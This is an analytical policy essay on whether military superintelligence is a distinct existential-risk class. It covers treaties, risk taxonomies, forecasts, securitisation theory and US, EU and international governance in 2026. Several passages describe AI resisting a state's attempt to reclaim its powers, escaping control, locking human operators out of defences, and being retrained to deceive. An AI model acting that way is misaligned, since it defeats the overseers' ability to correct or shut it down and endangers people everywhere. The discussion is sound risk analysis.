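Two works address the question almost directly, and they divide the danger differently. In *Optimising Peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, Draper divides it by who would be fighting. A single state might use artificial superintelligence (ASI) to wage war for global supremacy, or an ASI might wage such a war on its own behalf. In discussions of the treaty, the first is called ASI-enabled war and the second ASI-directed war. They correspond closely to domination and loss of control, respectively.

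Draper adds that one can turn into the other. For example, a state might give its AI broad powers to win a war, try to take them back, and find that the AI uses them to resist. This is a reason to study the two together, since a strategist who looked only at the war would stop at the state's victory and miss the AI's resistance afterward.

The proposed remedy covers both kinds of war. States that joined the treaty would agree not to declare or fight wars against one another and to take complaints to the United Nations. The treaty would come into force once 40 states had ratified it. An optional protocol would deal with ending civil wars, and a separate convention would ban cyberweapons and weapons based on AGI or superintelligence.

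Some evidence suggests that states would sign. The political scientist Giovanni Mantilla found that self-interest and a wish to look civilised both helped persuade the United States and Britain to join the 1949 Geneva Conventions. But states that sign may not comply. Germany, Italy, Japan and most other powers renounced war as an instrument of policy in the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, and the Second World War began eleven years later. The UN Charter already forbids most uses of force between states.

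The treaty would help even less against a superintelligence acting for itself. Its supporters hope that such a system would treat the treaty as evidence that humanity values peace, and might try to keep its good standing among those who had signed. They even suggest inviting a young superintelligence to sign. This could help if the AI cared about human approval, but an AI with other goals could understand the treaty and ignore it. Draper's two kinds of war therefore need different remedies, because a treaty that might restrain governments is no substitute for technical work on the AI's goals.

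Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, divide the dangers of a race to superintelligence into three: a state's rival could overtake it, the race could cause a war, or humanity could lose control of the AI. They consider the first two familiar from past arms races and only the loss of control new.

This agrees with the table except on the danger of being overtaken. In earlier races the loser usually got another chance. Germany lost its naval race with Britain and then the First World War, but was a great power again within twenty years. A state that lost to a rival with superintelligence might never recover its independence. Rendall and colleagues come close to saying this. They note that a decisive lead could replace anarchy, meaning the absence of any authority above states, with hierarchy. If that hierarchy could last forever, being overtaken is a somewhat less familiar danger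 than they suggest.

Loss of control also reverses an ordinary rule of military competition, that a state normally benefits when a rival's new missile does not work. If a rival's superintelligence escapes its control, everyone is in danger, so each state has an interest in helping the others make their AI safe. Even this has a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation.

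Nothing in the paper limits this new danger to armed forces. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that commercial competition could also lead developers to loosen their safeguards. Their argument therefore supports treating uncontrolled superintelligence as a separate class of risk, whoever builds it, more than it supports treating its military use as one.

### Where existing classifications put military use

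People who discuss AI risk often divide it into accidents, where a system does something nobody intended, and misuse, where someone uses a system to do harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, added structural risk, where technology changes the situation so that even competent, well-meaning people feel pressure to make dangerous choices.

Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. The railways did not malfunction and nobody misused them, but on one disputed interpretation, their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to start and spread a war that many governments entered defensively.

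A more recent case shows how the choice of category affects the remedy. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that if it was oversensitive, the car would look bad beside its competitors. People who called the crash a technical accident would have tried to improve the sensors and left the competitive pressure on the engineers unchanged.

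Military AI poses risks in all three categories. The false report about the Chinese ship was an accident, and a bid for world domination would be misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example of structural risk is a state's fear that AI could help an enemy find its hidden nuclear weapons. That fear might push the state to escalate first, even if no AI took part in the fighting. The categories also overlap, and *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* notes that a category for risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries.

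Other schemes also split the four mechanisms. The overview by Hendrycks and colleagues puts military AI under "AI race", along with companies that rush out unsafe products. It places permanent rule through surveillance under "malicious use" and loss of control under "rogue AIs". Its remaining category, "organisational risks", covers accidents and leaks at the institutions that develop and use AI. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes three paths from AI to global catastrophe and separates warfare and military escalation from loss of control, which he links most directly to extinction.

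*TASRA* comes closest to giving military use its own category. Critch and Russell sort risks by whose actions cause them and whether those people acted deliberately, and one of their six types is weaponisation by states. They separate states from criminals because technical safeguards that keep AI from criminals may also work against states without strong AI laboratories, but not against more capable ones. In discussing those more capable states, they consider drones that could kill large numbers of people and AI tools that might help governments negotiate. A war that automated systems started by accident would probably belong under "diffusion of responsibility", where Critch and Russell put the 2010 flash crash.

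These schemes spread military use across several categories because they sort risks by cause or responsibility, while "military" describes who uses the AI. Road-safety researchers likewise sort crashes by speed and alcohol, and rarely by the driver's occupation.

In 2020 Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg proposed sorting extinction risks instead by how a disaster starts (origin), how it grows to a global scale (scaling) and how it reaches the last survivors (endgame). They match these stages with prevention, response and resilience. A nuclear war reaches a global scale easily but is less likely to reach the last survivors, because the smoke eventually clears, whereas a hostile superintelligence could keep looking for them.

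The scheme also works for lock-in if the endgame is defined as whatever stops people from recovering. Domination and loss of control then have similar endgames, because each leaves in place a ruler or a machine that can defeat every attempt to recover. Nothing comparable remains after escalation to nuclear war, and a race has only the endgame of the disaster it leads to. The stages therefore put domination and loss of control in one group and escalation and racing in another. A civilian AI that seized power would belong in the same group as a military one that did so.

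Governments usually sort by hazard. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a RAND report that the US government commissioned to meet a legal requirement, covers six hazards: AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. AI and nuclear war have separate entries, but the AI entry begins with the statement that AI amplifies other dangers, including nuclear war. A chart also separates "AI's effects on existing risks" from AGI whose goals people have failed to align with their own. On that division, escalation is an effect on existing risks, and loss of control falls under unaligned AGI.

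Willis and colleagues list remedies for nuclear war and for AI that hardly overlap. To make nuclear war less likely, they list lower international tensions and fewer or less powerful weapons. For AI, they list trustworthy systems and a pause in development until safety protocols exist. Countries can prepare to recover from nuclear war by storing food and medical supplies, but the report marks preparation for recovery from an AI catastrophe "not applicable". These differences support the view that loss of control needs its own plans. They do not establish that recovery would be impossible, because the report gives uncertainty about what might happen as the reason for the "not applicable" entry.

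### Estimates for nuclear war and AI

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 10 from unaligned AI.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, asked specialists and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, to debate similar questions. They estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100, and of a lesser catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The figures for the tournament are medians:

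| Estimate | Nuclear war | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, existential catastrophe | 0.1% | 10% |
| Specialists, extinction | 0.55% | 3% |
| Superforecasters, extinction | 0.074% | 0.38% |
| Specialists, a tenth of humanity killed | 8% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, a tenth of humanity killed | 4% | 2.1% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to kill everyone. Dividing their median estimates for extinction by those for catastrophe suggests that about 1 in 54 nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with 1 in 6 AI catastrophes. The specialists' medians give 1 in 15 and 1 in 4. This method is rough because the median forecaster on one question may not be the median forecaster on another. Still, both groups judged AI catastrophes much harder to survive, which fits the difference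 between the two risks on the test of recovery.

These are opinions, and the ones about AI are old, because the tournament ended shortly before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In a 2024 study by the same institute, which covered only nuclear weapons, the median expert gave a 5 per cent chance of a nuclear catastrophe with more than 10 million deaths by 2045, and the median superforecaster gave 1 per cent. Willis and colleagues found that estimates of the chance of any nuclear war this century ranged from negligible to over 80 per cent. They gave no figure for AI because there was little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling to support one.

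### How a new class could count the same risk twice

None of these lists has a separate entry for military superintelligence. Adding one could easily count the same risk twice, because an estimate for AI usually includes catastrophes that AI might cause through armed forces.

Suppose a forecaster gives nuclear war a 1 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe and AI a 10 per cent chance. Suppose also that a fifth of the AI risk runs through war, perhaps because a military race leads to carelessness or an army gives an AI too much power. That fifth is 2 percentage points:

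| | Original list | New class, counted correctly | New class, counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| AI | 10% | 8% | 10% |
| Military superintelligence | – | 2% | 2% |
| Total | 11% | 11% | 13% |

The new class has to take its 2 points from the AI line. A forecaster who leaves that line at 10 per cent has increased the total to 13 per cent without discovering any new danger. (Adding the lines treats the catastrophes as mutually exclusive. If they were independent, the original total would be 10.9 per cent, which makes little difference here.)

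The original list may contain a smaller error of the same kind. If a chatbot's false report led to a nuclear war, a nuclear specialist would count the war as nuclear risk, and an AI specialist might count it as AI risk. If such wars accounted for 0.2 percentage points and were included in both lines, the correct total would be 10.8 per cent rather than 11.

The same difficulty arises in recording causes of death. A doctor can record that a patient with diabetes died of pneumonia, but official statistics normally count the death once, under one underlying cause. Similarly, a list of existential risks could keep separate entries for nuclear war and AI and note how much of each risk involves war. In the example, that would be all of the nuclear risk and a fifth of the AI risk, or 3 of the 11 points.

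### Great-power war as a risk factor

Ord uses the idea of a risk factor for this purpose. His best-known example is war between great powers. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen explain in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) that such a war could lead countries to use weapons of mass destruction or spend more on inventing worse ones.

Ord guessed that about a tenth of existential risk would disappear if everyone knew that the great powers would not fight each other over the next hundred years. He put the total risk at about 1 in 6, so a tenth of it is roughly 1.7 percentage points.

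The 1.7 points that Ord attributes to great-power war are about 17 times his estimate for nuclear war, which is 0.1 points. Even if peace removed all the nuclear risk, the other 1.6 points would have to come from other risks, such as AI or engineered diseases. On Ord's numbers, great-power war is dangerous to humanity mainly because it makes other catastrophes more likely. The numbers are rough guesses, but they support treating military use as something that raises AI risk rather than as a separate risk.

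Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI could increase existential risk long before anyone builds AGI, partly by contributing to an arms race. The hostility from such a race makes war more likely, and the prospect of war makes governments want more powerful AI.

Because of this loop, the risk does not divide neatly between AI and war. Preventing a war might avert an AI catastrophe, and slowing AI might avert a war. Either measure could remove the same 2 points in the example, so adding their benefits would count those points twice. This overlap makes it harder to compare the value of the two measures, but it does not increase the total risk.

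### The case for a separate class

Pandemics offer a good precedent for a class of risk that cuts across existing ones. Willis and colleagues show intentional pandemics separately from natural ones, although doctors would use vaccines and hospitals against both. There is strong evidence that natural pandemics will become more common, but little evidence from which to estimate the chance of a deliberate one. An attacker can also choose a pathogen for its power to kill. Someone could similarly argue for separating military superintelligence from ordinary war, since it combines an old human purpose with a much more capable means.

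Treating this risk as a separate class could also reveal conflicts between remedies. Willis and colleagues list air and missile defences and attacks on enemy nuclear forces as ways to limit the damage from nuclear war. These might save many lives in a war with today's weapons. With superintelligence, both could form part of a disarming strike, and a rival that anticipated them might attack first. An official responsible only for limiting the damage from nuclear war could therefore do that job well and still make domination and preventive war more likely.

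Military needs also conflict with the remedies proposed for AI risk. Willis and colleagues recommend human oversight in high-risk settings and the ability to modify or withdraw an AI system that causes harm, but commanders may want a system that acts faster than people can follow and keeps working under attack. Neither nuclear planners nor civilian AI researchers normally have to reconcile these demands.

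Finally, several mechanisms could operate in turn within one military programme. A government that feared a rival could rush and end up with an AI whose goals it misunderstood. That AI could help the government disarm every other state, then turn on the government itself. Specialists who each studied one step might judge it manageable and miss how quickly it led to the next.

### The case against a separate class

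The precedent of engineered pandemics is of limited help, because they have remedies that natural ones don't. Companies that make synthetic DNA, for example, can check orders for dangerous sequences. The best candidate for a remedy specific to military superintelligence is a rule that keeps it out of the command of weapons. But in their overview, Hendrycks and colleagues already recommend a broader rule, which covers both armies and power grids, against using AI anywhere that shutting it down would be extremely costly or impossible, such as in critical infrastructure.

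A separate class would also have awkward boundaries. The AI systems that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 belonged to a company, not an army. The Pentagon is giving its staff access to leading AI models, some of which also have civilian users, so the same model might help a student with an essay and an officer with a target list. If that model later escaped control, it would make little sense to classify the catastrophe by who was using it. Limiting the class to superintelligence would exclude the ship case, one of the few documented examples of AI bringing two nuclear powers closer to a clash.

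Treating the risk as its own class would also do little to improve estimates. Decades of false alarms give some idea of how often nuclear warnings go wrong, but no superintelligence has ever escaped, so there is no similar record for that risk. An average of the two estimates would be less informative than either one alone. A government checking whether its precautions worked would still have to assess each mechanism separately.

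The best argument for treating the risk as a class of its own is that the remedies conflict. These conflicts are real, but they are a reason for nuclear planners and AI specialists to review each other's plans. A third group responsible for military superintelligence would still have to consult both, and might give each of them an excuse to ignore the connection between their work.

The case against treating this risk as a class of its own is stronger. Escalation and arms races belong with the risks of war, and loss of control belongs with the problem of controlling AI in general, where military use is a serious risk factor. Domination is harder to classify because it uses the methods of war but, unlike war, could be permanent. If a new class is worth having, permanent control by a ruler or an AI that nobody can remove would be a better one than military superintelligence. It would include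 a civilian AI that seized power as well as a conquering state, and would exclude nuclear escalation.

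## Whether the problem belongs to military strategy or to long-run risk analysis

Permanent rule by one government or by an AI would harm people everywhere, but the officials who decide how armed forces use AI work for one country and usually plan only a few years ahead. Military strategists study how a state can use or threaten force to get its way against rivals. Long-run risk analysts, such as Bostrom and Ord, study existential risks, whoever causes them, so the two groups can reach opposite conclusions about the same weapon.

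### One decision, judged in two ways

Suppose a government could put a new AI in charge of its air and cyber defences. The AI is more capable than the present system, but the government's engineers understand it less well.

A strategist would first ask what weapons the rival has, what it intends, and whether it will soon have a similar AI. The strategist would then judge the new system by what it does for the country over the planning period (five years in the Pentagon's main spending plan). A risk analyst would first ask how much harm the AI could do at worst and whether anyone could undo it. The analyst would count harm to foreigners and to people not yet born as much as harm to citizens, and would give heavy weight to even a small chance of permanent loss.

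Some invented numbers show how this can lead to different decisions. Suppose the country has a 10 per cent chance of war in the next ten years. If war comes, it has a 50 per cent chance of losing with its present system, but only 30 per cent with the new AI. The new AI also has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of permanently escaping human control, or about 1 per cent over ten years. The ruin of the country, by defeat or by loss of control, counts as a loss of 100. Loss of control would ruin every other country too. If this country has 4 per cent of the world's people, roughly the American share, the loss to the world is 2,500 on the same scale.

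| | Present system | New AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of defeat | 5% | 3% |
| Chance of losing control | 0% | 1% |
| Expected loss to the country | 5 | 4 |
| Expected loss to the world | 5 | 28 |

The strategist deploys the new AI, while the risk analyst keeps the present system. The analyst doesn't need to count later generations to reach that answer, because counting the other 96 per cent of people alive today is enough.

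A short planning period also hides how the danger builds up. The chance of losing control is only 0.5 per cent over five years but 9.5 per cent over a century, so twenty successive teams of planners could each accept a risk that looked small.

The risk analyst can go wrong by forgetting the rival. If the rival deploys a similar AI anyway, restraint lowers the chance of a loss of control over the decade from about 2 per cent to 1 per cent, not to zero. The table also assumes that defeat harms only one country. Suppose instead that there is a chance $\pi$ that the winner would go on to rule the world permanently, and that this would be as bad as losing control of the AI. The new AI is then better for the world when

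$$0.02\,[100(1-\pi) + 2500\pi] > 0.01 \times 2500$$

so when $\pi$ is above 48 per cent. Later generations hardly change this. However many there are, the threshold never rises above 50 per cent, because a longer future makes both permanent outcomes worse in the same proportion. It matters much more how bad the rival's rule would be. If it were only half as bad as losing control, the new AI would merely break even when $\pi$ was 100 per cent.

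The decision therefore depends on how likely a victor is to gain lasting domination, which strategists are better placed to judge, and on how likely the AI is to escape control, which they are not trained to estimate.

A military programme can consider long-run risks. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might set off a runaway reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone. The physicist Hans Bethe calculated that this was practically impossible, and the American bomb project continued. But Bethe could rely on well-understood physics, and nobody can yet do a comparable calculation for an AI's goals.

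### Two officers' cases for a new strategy

Patrick Sullivan, a US Army lieutenant colonel in the Army War College's class of 2017, argued in War Room that the AI threat should become a permanent part of national security and military strategy. He argued that superintelligence was realistic and that nobody could limit it. He expected it to come from companies outside the defence industry whose interests differed from US interests, and he thought it would threaten all of humanity. Participants in an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford had already rated superintelligent AI a more likely cause of human extinction within a century than nuclear war or engineered pandemics.

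Sullivan argued that ordinary threat assessment would struggle with superintelligence. Officers usually distinguish what an enemy will most likely do from the most dangerous thing it could do. Sullivan thought these were the same for a superintelligence, because controlling it would require a goal that stayed safe under all future conditions, and nobody could foresee them all. His argument rests partly on defining the singularity as an unintended event, which rules out control regardless of the evidence.

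Sullivan's prediction about companies has held up well, but it weakens his remedy. An army can prepare for a hostile AI, but it has little influence over how a company trains one, and Sullivan thought the United States was very unlikely to be able to steer research away from superintelligence. He also described a threat to all humanity but defined the strategy's aim as defending American life, liberty and property.

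Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by Marine Corps University Press, doubts that existing strategy can cope at all with superintelligence, which he calls "AGI". Western strategists think in terms of ends, ways and means, where a government chooses the ends and its weapons are among the means. Nuclear weapons fit this scheme because they do only what people built them to do, whereas an AGI could choose new ends for itself.

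Zweibelson therefore proposes a "techno-eschatological" philosophy of war. He adapts the idea from the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, who used "eschatological" for the belief that history is heading towards a final battle after which there will be no more war. He also imagines a "phantasmal war", in which an AGI attacks a society's shared sense of reality until people cannot tell that they have lost, or even that there was a war. This idea is nearly impossible to test, because one would expect to see no evidence of such a war even if it had happened.

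Despite these doubts about strategy, Zweibelson wants what he calls the Free World to win the race. He recommends sanctions, export controls on chips and tighter secrecy. He thinks a lead of three to six months might not be enough, but one or two years could leave time to proceed carefully. These are familiar tools of Cold War competition, and his own fictional scenarios suggest that they would not be enough. In both scenarios, the United States puts an AGI in charge of its defences in 2030. In one, the American and Chinese systems destroy each other and nearly all advanced technology, and in the other, human operators are locked out of the system.

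Zweibelson acknowledges that the winner might earn only "a ring-side ticket to its own destruction", and that a state about to lose might consider a nuclear first strike. His account of the danger is more convincing than his remedy. A lead makes the world safer only if the leading state uses it to slow down, which will be hard for a government that believes the contest is existential.

### What JASON advised the Pentagon

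In January 2017 JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government, gave the Pentagon nearly the opposite advice from Sullivan's. JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* recommended only a "modest" portfolio of research on AGI, which was not then advancing rapidly, and much more support for AI that helps people do their work.

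JASON also separated public fears about AI from military needs. Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity* reported that the group considered existential fears about AI uninformed at best and traced them to "dire predictions about one small area of research". The Federation of American Scientists (2017) quoted a passage in which JASON described existing autonomous weapons as "not even a small step" towards machines that set their own goals. JASON thought the word "autonomy" confused people because it could mean either free will or the ability to follow complicated rules.

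JASON looked only at unclassified basic research, and the Pentagon was free to ignore its advice. JASON's assessment was a reasonable description of AI in 2017 but a poor guide to the next decade, since the leading AI companies now aim openly at AGI and the Pentagon is adopting their models. The rate of progress is a sensible basis for setting next year's research budget, but a weaker one for dismissing a danger that would be just as large if it arrived in twenty years.

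JASON was right to warn that nobody knew how to prove AI systems safe and reliable enough for military use. It described neural networks as "almost unknowably intricate", with failures that people had little intuition for. JASON treated this as an obstacle to adopting AI, whereas researchers who fear a loss of control see the same ignorance as a danger to everyone. An army that cannot check how a targeting program works will face a harder version of that problem with superintelligence, so the existential fear and the military need for provably safe systems were more closely related than JASON thought.

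### How an issue becomes a question of survival

Whether or not the danger is real, calling it a security problem changes what a government can do about it. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde explained how this works in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the standard account of securitisation:

1. Someone with authority declares that a threat endangers the survival of something valuable, usually the state. Scholars call the thing to be protected the referent object.
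2. The speaker demands measures that normal politics would not allow, such as secrecy or emergency powers.
3. An audience, such as the legislature or the public, accepts the claim and tolerates the measures.

*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) explains that an attempt without that acceptance is only a "securitising move". Sullivan's essay was one, and such a move can fail even when the danger is real.

Wæver meant the theory partly as a warning. Other scholars in the 1990s wanted governments to treat poverty and the environment as security issues. According to *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023), he objected that these scholars had not considered how the "us and them" thinking of security policy would affect those subjects.

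In 2009 Buzan and Wæver extended securitisation theory to "macrosecuritisation", in which the referent object (the thing to be protected) can be as large as the planet or all humanity. Nathan Sears built on this idea in *Existential Security* (2020), where he called for a security policy whose central aim was the survival of humankind. States and global institutions would carry out the policy and plan generations ahead. In effect, security officials would adopt the aims of long-run risk analysis.

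Hobson and Corry see two dangers in this. The first is that humanity has no government, so somebody would have to speak for it, and that might be a "global security elite" from the most powerful countries. The second is that emergency powers might become permanent. Hobson and Corry distinguish a threat, which is close and has a direct cause, from a risk, which is a condition that might lead to harm later. A government can give up emergency powers when a threat has passed, but the risk of a dangerous invention never passes. Their example is Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" of 2019, which they think leads towards worldwide surveillance and preventive policing. Such a system might stop someone from building a catastrophic weapon, but it would also give a would-be world dictator much of what they need for a lock-in.

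Governments that describe AI threats in similar terms may not adopt the same policies either. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares the United States, the European Union and China, and finds that their measures differ despite this similar language because each has its own institutions and habits of government.

### Why it failed for nuclear weapons

After 1945 many people described the atomic bomb as a danger to all humanity, but governments built thousands of bombs anyway. Matthew Rendall, a co-author of the October 2026 paper on the AI race, examines why in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026). He builds on Sears's work and summarises the main argument in *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*.

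Attempts to bring atomic energy under international control failed partly because people disagreed when it mattered most. Leading scientists and many politicians wanted such control, or even a world government. President Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. By the time most people recognised the danger, states had come to rely on the bomb. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control while its effects are unclear and is hard to give up by the time they are clear.

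If nuclear weapons do deter major wars, people alive today get most of the benefit and pass much of the risk to later generations. If the chance of nuclear war is 0.5 per cent a year, a generation of 30 years faces a 14 per cent chance, which its leaders might accept. Over ten generations, the chance is 78 per cent.

Rendall does not think most people make this calculation coldly. Surveys found that many Americans and Russians believed nuclear war had a sizable chance of killing them, yet most did not list it among their country's biggest problems. Howard Schuman and colleagues found in 1986 that people saw nuclear war as more distant than unemployment or inflation and felt unable to do anything about it.

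Rendall concludes that nuclear weapons are a bad bargain because "sooner or later we will use them". That prediction holds only if the yearly risk does not fall fast enough. If the risk were 10 per cent in the first decade and then halved every decade, the total would never exceed 19 per cent. So a world that cannot abolish nuclear weapons can still avoid most of the danger by steadily reducing the yearly risk. Governments have not clearly done so. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, argues that the international order has put preserving existing nuclear arrangements ahead of addressing the threat to humanity. *Apocalyptic imaginaries* finds a similar pattern in debates on nuclear weapons and military AI: talk of the apocalypse is leading more to risk management and limits on who may have the technology, and less to disarmament or bans.

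Rendall is less sure that the lesson applies to AI. Nuclear war is what Bostrom calls a state risk, because the danger lasts as long as the weapons do. Many people think of superintelligence as a transition risk, which would end once someone had built a safe system. But making AI safe could be a long and untidy process, more like curing all disease than curing polio, and a safe system might not stay safe. Each improvement in military AI could then look like a small gamble with a large reward, just as another year of nuclear deterrence does. The AI case is more hopeful in one respect, because governments still have a chance to control superintelligence before they depend on it.

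### How security language can feed a race

Securitisation can also make matters worse when it succeeds. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, and the researcher Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China that American companies use the story of a race with China to oppose regulation, and that a winner-takes-all story makes international cooperation harder. They do not think China is racing towards AGI, so in their view warnings about a Chinese rival could help to create one.

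Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper ÓhÉigeartaigh co-wrote, gives examples. In 2024, opponents of a California bill on safety testing warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's comments on the government's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times. In 2017, by one account, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an AGI version of the Manhattan Project. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch.

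Such warnings work because few politicians will risk defeat for the sake of regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how a security framing turns choices with several reasonable answers into yes-or-no questions of national survival. Security agencies can also classify information and restrict who takes part in a programme, so fewer outsiders can check whether the threat is real.

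Concern for humanity has sometimes entered policy through arguments about rival countries. Transformer traces President Biden's limits on chip exports to China partly to officials and advisers who feared that the first country to reach AGI would gain lasting dominance. They included Jason Matheny, who had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford. A foundation concerned with global catastrophes, which is also Transformer's main funder, funded think tanks that helped shape the policy. Under President Trump, several senior officials rejected the idea that AGI was near, but talk of a race with China continued.

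This does not show that the warnings were false, since a company can profit from a true one. The evidence that American language has changed Chinese policy is also weak. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai said the American plan made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules, but this is one person's account. Rendall and colleagues point out that saying too little is also risky. Leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a preventive war over it but more likely to underestimate the danger of losing control.

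### What only security institutions can do

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that national security is the most effective framework for dealing with advanced AI, and that governments can learn from how they handled earlier technologies with both civilian and catastrophic uses. The practical case for this is strong, because states have the spies, satellites and export controls needed to find a secret AI project or slow it down. Only the people who run nuclear weapons can carry out a risk analyst's recommendation that no AI should command them.

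Security institutions have also given up weapons. In 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme of offensive biological weapons after a review that included the Pentagon, and a treaty banning such weapons followed in 1972. The precedent is only partly encouraging, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly built a huge programme of its own. The weapons were also easier for American officials to give up because they doubted that they were of much military use, whereas superintelligence would look far more useful.

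Armed forces and intelligence agencies have to carry out much of any solution, as the reply shows, but they need not also decide how much risk to humanity is acceptable. In 1974 the US Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, partly because one agency was both promoting nuclear power and judging whether it was safe. A defence ministry that wants a more capable AI and alone decides whether it is safe enough has the same conflict of interest.

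### Who is responsible in 2026

The American law closest to long-run risk analysis is the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. It required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess catastrophic and existential risks, including those from new technologies, and to report again every ten years. The law led to the RAND assessment by Willis and colleagues. It defines existential risk as human extinction, which excludes a permanent world dictatorship, although that could still count as a global catastrophe. The act gives Homeland Security no power to stop a military programme.

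Congress separately required the Pentagon, in the defence authorisation act for 2026, to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, under the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must prepare policy for AI more advanced than any that exists, including AGI, and study what rivals are doing. Its report is due by 31 January 2027, and its mandate ends in December 2027. AGI, which JASON treated as a modest side interest, is now a subject for the department's most senior officials, but the officials who will judge its risks also want the capability.

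The White House Accord on Super Intelligence deals with companies, and its commitments are voluntary. On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

European law on AI is binding but exempts military uses. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a system also has civilian uses, the act covers those. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI likewise excludes national defence. European governments generally regard defence as a national matter, so these exemptions are not surprising, but they exclude the uses in which an AI would have the most destructive power.

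International talks do cover armed forces, but their outcomes are not binding. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain, with Russia and North Korea voting against. A year later it adopted a resolution on the dangers of AI in nuclear command, though Russia and the United States both opposed it. The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM, in 2023. At the February 2026 summit in Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a statement of principles. Neither the United States nor China signed, although the United States had endorsed the previous summit's statement in 2024.

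The United States and China have made little progress toward agreement on AI. Their 2024 understanding on human control of nuclear weapons covers only one use of it. According to Transformer, The Wall Street Journal reported in 2026 that the two countries were considering official talks on AI, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. But in a paper dated 2 June, the historian Ferguson (2026) saw little sign of an arms control agreement. He described two "barely controlled" races, one between companies and one between the superpowers, restrained only by money and physical limits.

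### What falls between them

Suppose an American company trains a superintelligence, passes its outside audit and supplies a copy to the Pentagon. The armed forces then retrain the copy on secret data so that it can deceive enemies and keep working under attack. The company's auditors may never see the retrained version. European law would exempt that version even at a base in Germany, as long as its use was purely military. Homeland Security could describe the danger in its next ten-year report. The steering committee could examine the danger sooner, but it is temporary and works for a department whose job is to win wars. Nobody has a clear duty to weigh the harm to people in other countries, who would suffer most of the damage if control failed.

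A less obvious gap is that none of these laws or talks includes a clear request to study whether the United States, if it gained a decisive strategic advantage, could end up under rulers whom later generations could not remove. American officials have good reason to study what would happen if China gained such an advantage. But to a strategist an American advantage looks like victory, and the risk analysts who would worry about it have no part in the decision.

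Rendall and colleagues note that international relations scholars have concentrated on narrow AI, which does particular tasks, and have paid little attention to superintelligence. Analysts of long-run risk have studied superintelligence for decades, but usually without access to war plans or classified tests.

To fill these gaps, a review of military AI would need people from both fields, with security clearances and some independence from the armed forces. Strategists would have to estimate how likely a rival is to deploy a similar system and whether a defeat could become permanent. Risk analysts and engineers would have to estimate the chance of losing control and count the harm to everyone. In the earlier example, the new AI lowers the chance of defeat by two percentage points and raises the chance of losing control by one, and a government would need both figures to make the decision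 well.
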